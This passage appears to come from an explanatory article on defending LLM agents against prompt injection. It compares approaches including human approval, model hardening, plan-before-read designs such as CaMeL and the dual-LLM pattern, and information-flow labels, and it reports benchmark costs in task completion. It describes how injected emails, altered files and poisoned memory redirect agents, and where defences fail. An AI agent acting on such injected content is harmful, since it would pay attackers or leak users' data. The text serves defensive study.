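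Human approval is a weak substitute for a cut when people approve almost everything. In the paid-tester study that Anthropic cites for auto mode, only 13.6% of 1,053 people refused a clearly dangerous command. If users of the three-channel agent refused at that rate, and one refusal ended the attack, the risk would fall only from 0.0995 to 0.086. People may be more careful when requests are rare.

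### Hardening the model or restricting the agent

Hardening means making the model less likely to follow injected text, through training or filters. In the three-channel example, lowering the injection rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the root probability to about 0.01, which is lower than closing both strong channels achieves. Hardening also protects against attacks that need no exit, such as deleting the user's mail.

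However, the remaining 1% adds up over repeated attempts. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but no chance if all the agent's exits are closed. The injection probes in Claude Code likewise reduced successful attempts much more than they reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

This is why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. The argument is strongest where attackers can search for the other 5%. If an attacker gets only one try, the defence still makes success 20 times less likely.

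Restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement to take effect, but they cover only the outcomes the owner has listed. The owner needs hardening for the rest.

### Planning before reading

Some designs restrict the agent but still let it send data out. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content. A second model reads that content and can only return values. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any tool output.

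An attacker's email then can't add a payment to a plan that contains none, but it may still influence one that is already planned, for example by supplying a false account number. CaMeL therefore also labels data and checks the labels before each tool call, a technique called information-flow control.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two common labels for data. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The system can then refuse a payment that untrusted text influenced, or an email to someone who isn't allowed to read its contents.

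*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates the effects of planning and labels. It examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never produce, so planning before reading should defeat it. In the other 47, the attack could fit the plan, so the labels matter.

Planning first can fail if the plan lets the data determine which tools run. When CaMeL's planner was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, it wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file. An injection succeeded when label checks were off.

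Ouyang and Hou point out that existing planners with flow control also lose the labels when the agent saves a summary to memory. In their scripted tests of three routes for poisoning memory, checking who had signed each entry blocked one route, while tracking what each entry was derived from blocked all three.

### What restrictions cost in useful work

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested five such defences, including their own, on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

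| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Whenever one of the four older defences improved security, the agents also completed less useful work. Some of the security came from the agents doing little, since four models with DRIFT let no attack through but completed less than 10% of tasks.

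In all four older defences, the agent's own model writes the rules or the plan that ordinary code then enforces. When the model wrote rules about what to allow, as in Progent, its mistakes let attacks through, but when it wrote the program to run, as in CaMeL, they usually made the task fail. With CaMeL, one model failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of runs.

Before the agent reads tool results, CapLite instead fixes the list of actions that change anything. It carries out an action only if details such as the recipient or the amount appear in the user's request. Injected text can still affect the wording of a message or the final answer. Requests for a missing detail explain only 8–12% of its failures on ordinary tasks. In 43% of the failures, the plan lacked a necessary action, so a better model might fail less often.

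Label checks can also make stronger models complete far fewer tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. It completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when label checks were off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. With so few tasks, each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

The checks stopped few additional attacks in those runs. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 240 completed attack runs with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5 without the checks, and in none with them. Planning first therefore provided most of the protection against these attacks, while the checks reduced useful work by about 30 points to stop attacks that succeeded in roughly 1% of runs. Those remaining attacks matter more if an attacker can find such cases deliberately.

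Muruaga's bans on combinations interfered less with user tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reduced task completion by an average of 13.9 percentage points, ranging from 4 for travel tasks to 19 for banking. The average loss was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions. This design lets the model read everything, so the smaller loss could come from the looser restrictions, the stronger model or both.

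Benchmarks may understate how much labels restrict an agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced Microsoft's FIDES planner, marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The owner of a real system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use and would have to mark more of them.

In *AGATE* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked data by matching copied text in three working agent programs. Their system blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. It also failed to track data that the agent had rewritten.

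Labels can also spread until they block much of an agent's work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents. Once an agent touches sensitive data, everything it later produces counts as sensitive. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents reduced the spread. Direct links between agents also helped, because fewer agents passed on data they didn't need. But no arrangement prevented the problem entirely, so owners also need a controlled way to remove labels. The simulation used no language model and counted tool calls made under a sensitive label, which a real system might not block.

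### Do restrictions remove what makes agents useful?

People use agents largely because agents can read something and decide what to do next. A planner that never sees the content can't base its next step on it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the email has to influence the agent's actions.

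Restrictions also take work and money. A CaMeL planner needs the format of each tool's output before it receives any output, so the owner must document it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that model calls for 17 computer-use tasks, with up to five attempts each, cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives a restricted agent no human help, but counts an unrestricted agent's tasks as complete even though a careful owner would require approval for many of its actions. They propose comparing agents by the share of tasks they complete with at most k approvals per task. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the label rules into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia.

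This reply works for owners who would otherwise approve actions one by one. It is weaker for someone using Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier has already replaced most approvals. The restrictions would save that owner few approvals and would still limit what the agent can do.

A system can also let someone lift a restriction when the task requires it. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email as trusted, and then carry out ten tasks from it without asking for approval ten times. But if the user wrongly endorses a hostile email, that one approval permits all ten tasks.

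In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planning model can endorse data before it reads anything untrusted. Randori completed 65% to 75% of banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attack runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack, but it also couldn't carry out genuine requests of the same kind.

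An owner can also limit when a restriction applies. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web without private data, then permanently lose external communication before opening internal systems. OpenAI leaves Lockdown Mode optional. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it to people whose work or data puts them at higher risk.
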